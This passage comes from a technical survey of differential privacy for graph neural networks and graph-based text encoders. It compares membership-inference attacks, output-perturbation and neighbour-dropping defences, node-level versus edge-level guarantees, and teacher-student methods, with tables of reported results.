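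They also ran a membership attack, which at a false positive rate of 1% found 10.4% of members on this collection without privacy and 2.6% with it. On a second collection, the figures were 65.2% and 0.0%. Guessing would find 1%, so the test was probably too coarse to measure a very small leak. Such tests matter most at large privacy budgets, because at ε = 10 the guarantee alone would permit an attack that finds more than 99.99% of members at this false positive rate. The guarantee is weaker still for a person who contributed several records.

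In *Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees* (2025), Huang, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned text encoders to give linked items similar embeddings. Their privacy guarantee covers an item and all its links. An earlier method in *Privately Learning from Graphs with Applications in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) protects only the links.

| Encoder and network | Before fine-tuning | ε = 4 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
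|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, citations | 4.4% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 28.1% |
| Llama2-7B, citations | 4.2% | 15.7% | 18.2% | 32.8% |
| BERT-base, products | 14.9% | 26.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% |
| Llama2-7B, products | 19.5% | 32.7% | 34.8% | 41.0% |

*How often the encoder ranked a true link first on a separate test network, in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.*

At ε = 4, the encoders kept between 40% and 61% of the improvement that fine-tuning without privacy would have given. Moving from ε = 10 to ε = 4 lost only about two percentage points, which seems worthwhile for the stronger privacy. But even ε = 4 allows an attack that finds 55% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and the main experiments include no membership attack to show how close a real one would get to that limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover the text on which BERT and Llama 2 were originally trained.

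### Changing what a graph model returns

Olatunji and colleagues proposed two defences that do not change the trained model. The first adds noise to the prediction vector. Adding independent noise to each probability often changes the predicted class, so they randomly divide the probabilities into two to four groups and add the same noise to every probability in a group.

The second defence changes the query. When someone submits a node with its surroundings, the model's owner keeps at most three of the node's direct neighbours, chosen at random. Olatunji and colleagues had noticed that their attack classifier tended to classify a node and its neighbours the same way, and they wanted to disrupt that pattern.

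They measured the cost as label loss, the share of queries for which the defence changes the predicted class.

| Data set | Weak noise (label loss 0) | Independent noise (0.1) | Grouped noise (0.1) | Fewer neighbours (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.813 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Citeseer | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Pubmed | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| Flickr | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.680 | 0.500 |
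| Reddit | 0.830 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.500 |

*AUC of the attack on a GCN after each defence, with the label loss in brackets. The weak noise is independent noise that changes no predicted class.*

Olatunji and colleagues report that their defences reduce the attacker's success by over 60%, a figure that describes the attack's precision on the two denser graphs, Flickr and Reddit. Dropping neighbours lowered precision by 65% on Flickr and 80% on Reddit, but by only 9% to 26% on the three sparse citation networks.

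The defence may also protect dense graphs less than the results suggest. Recall and AUC were both exactly 0.500, which suggests that the attack classifier gave every node the same label. The classifier was trained on a shadow model's outputs, and if that model used all of each node's neighbours, its outputs no longer resembled the target's. An attacker who knew about the defence could drop neighbours from the shadow model in the same way. Olatunji and colleagues wanted the defence to go unnoticed and did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

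An attacker can get around the defence more simply by submitting the node alone, which leaves no neighbours to drop. He and colleagues found that such queries usually worked better than queries with the neighbourhood. The calibrated BASE attack can also use them, so dropping neighbours would probably do little against it. If the owner adds noise to the probabilities and draws it afresh for each query, an attacker can reduce the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 answers. Olatunji and colleagues tested both defences only against their own 2021 attack, which does not adjust for how easy each node is to classify.

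An owner can go further and return only the predicted class, but Conti and colleagues' label-only attack still does better than guessing. Hiding the embedding layer doesn't prevent attacks either, since Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked the embedding behind a spam filter using only the filter's labels.

### Why protecting one node takes so much noise

Private training on graphs can protect either edges or nodes. Edge-level privacy limits the effect of adding or removing one edge on the trained model, while node-level privacy limits the effect of one node together with all its edges. Protecting a person's membership in a graph requires node-level privacy.

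Edge-level privacy is a poor substitute for node-level privacy. If each edge has a privacy budget of 1, the combined budget for a person with ten edges is 10, and the person's features and label have no protection. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) tests edge-private methods at budgets of 1, 5 and 9 against attacks that reconstruct the graph's edges, so its results provide no evidence about node membership.

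How hard node-level privacy is to achieve depends on how many nodes one node can influence. In a two-layer network that averages over neighbours, where no node has more than five neighbours, a node's features reach up to five nodes in the first layer and up to 20 more in the second. The node can therefore affect up to 25 gradients besides its own.

If the owner clips every gradient to length C, removing the node changes the sum of gradients by at most 51C. Losing the node's own gradient accounts for up to C, and each of the other 25 gradients could reverse direction, which adds up to 2C each. A record that affects only its own gradient changes the sum by at most C, so the same guarantee needs 51 times as much noise here. With up to ten neighbours per node, the factor is 201. Removing a single edge from the five-neighbour network affects at most ten gradients and changes the sum by at most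 20C.

### Noise on the gradients

This count is why methods that add noise to gradients first limit the number of neighbours. But choosing which edges to keep can itself reveal who is in the graph. Suppose each person may keep one edge, and the owner goes through the edges in order, keeping an edge if neither person has one yet. In the row A–B–C–D, this keeps A–B and C–D. If Z joins with an edge to A, and that edge comes first, the owner keeps Z–A and B–C instead, so adding one person has replaced the entire training set.

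Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, solve this problem for models whose training examples, such as emails, belong to pairs of people and so form the edges of a graph. They choose edges separately for each coordinate of the gradient, prioritising the largest values while limiting how much one person can change each sum. They compare this with fixed-graph privacy, a weaker guarantee that protects what a person wrote but not whom they wrote to.

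The two methods classified about equally well at the same budget on votes among Wikipedia users and comments on Reddit. The main drawback of full node-level privacy was slower training. Training on 50,000 Reddit comments took about five hours instead of nine minutes, although the model had only about 27,000 parameters. Both methods also discarded many examples from active users. The Reddit tests allowed two links per person, while the most active person had 176.

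These models classify each comment without aggregating its neighbours, so one person affects far fewer gradients than in a GNN. Bobocea and Smith also chose their settings using the private data without counting this against the privacy budget. They write that no practical training algorithm before theirs achieved full node-level privacy. If so, the budgets of Huang and colleagues probably apply only to the graph that remains after they randomly drop links before training.

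Adding noise to gradients also works for skip-gram embeddings, which are trained without passing node features through a network. *AdvSGM* (2025) describes one such method. *Structure-Preference Enabled Graph Embedding Generation under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that private embeddings with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 3.5 were competitive with non-private ones at giving similar vectors to nodes with similar positions in the graph.

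### Noise on neighbourhood aggregation

A GNN can instead add noise to the sum of each node's neighbours. If every vector has length at most 1, removing an edge changes two sums by at most 1 each, while removing a node with 50 neighbours changes 50 sums. *Convergent Privacy Framework for Multi-layer GNNs through Contractive Message Passing* (2025) cites a finding that GAP, a well-known method of this kind, miscalculates the effect of removing a node, so its node-level privacy budgets are unreliable.

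Repeated aggregation also makes embeddings worse. According to *Structure-Preference Enabled Graph Embedding Generation under Differential Privacy*, GAP learns embeddings poorly because it must add new noise to every sum at each training step. For the same total privacy guarantee, 100 steps with Gaussian noise require ten times as much noise per step as a single step would.

The *Convergent Privacy Framework* reports node-level results for its own method, CARIBOU. The last column below shows the largest share of members that any attack could find at a 1% false positive rate under the guarantee, ignoring δ.

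| ε | Accuracy on Cora | Accuracy on Photo | Members an attack could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 93.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 94.7% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 75.5% | 95.0% | 55% |
| 8 | 79.9% | 95.3% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 84.7% | 95.5% | over 99.9% |

Privacy budgets that rule out a strong attack reduce accuracy on Cora by 14 to 18 percentage points compared with ε = 32, but by less than two points on Photo, a denser network of products. Density probably contributes to the difference, because the same noise matters less in a sum over many similar neighbours than in a sum over two or three. These figures are the best the method reached at each budget, and searching for the best settings on private data uses some of the privacy budget.

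Real attacks may stay far below these limits. In the calibrated tests of Yıldırım and Khosla, adding noise to a GCN's last layer, a simpler defence, greatly reduced the estimated leak on Cora. Even with the noise, the estimate still allows posterior odds of about 120 to 1. Khosla showed that such tests do not reliably check a claimed privacy budget on graphs.

### A public student of private teachers

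In the third approach, the owner keeps secret the models trained on private data. The owner splits the private data among several teacher models, which vote on the labels of public examples. The owner then adds noise to the votes and trains a student model on the public examples with the resulting labels. If each private record goes to only one teacher, it can change only one vote per example, however many gradients it affected during that teacher's training. The privacy budget grows with the number of labels the teachers provide, but not with how long the student trains.

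*DP-GPL* (2025) applies this idea to graph prompts, small additions that adapt a trained GNN to a new task. With 50 public examples, it used at most ε = 0.36 of a privacy budget of 2. At ε = 0.36, an attack with a 1% false positive rate could identify at most about 1.5% of the members, whether or not it calibrates its scores.

This is much stronger protection than the other graph methods offer at their more accurate settings. However, it covers only the private data used to adapt the GNN, and the graph the GNN was first trained on could still leak. The owner also needs public examples from a similar graph. A hospital may have no public patient data to label, and splitting its contact network among teachers would cut many of the edges that make a GNN useful.
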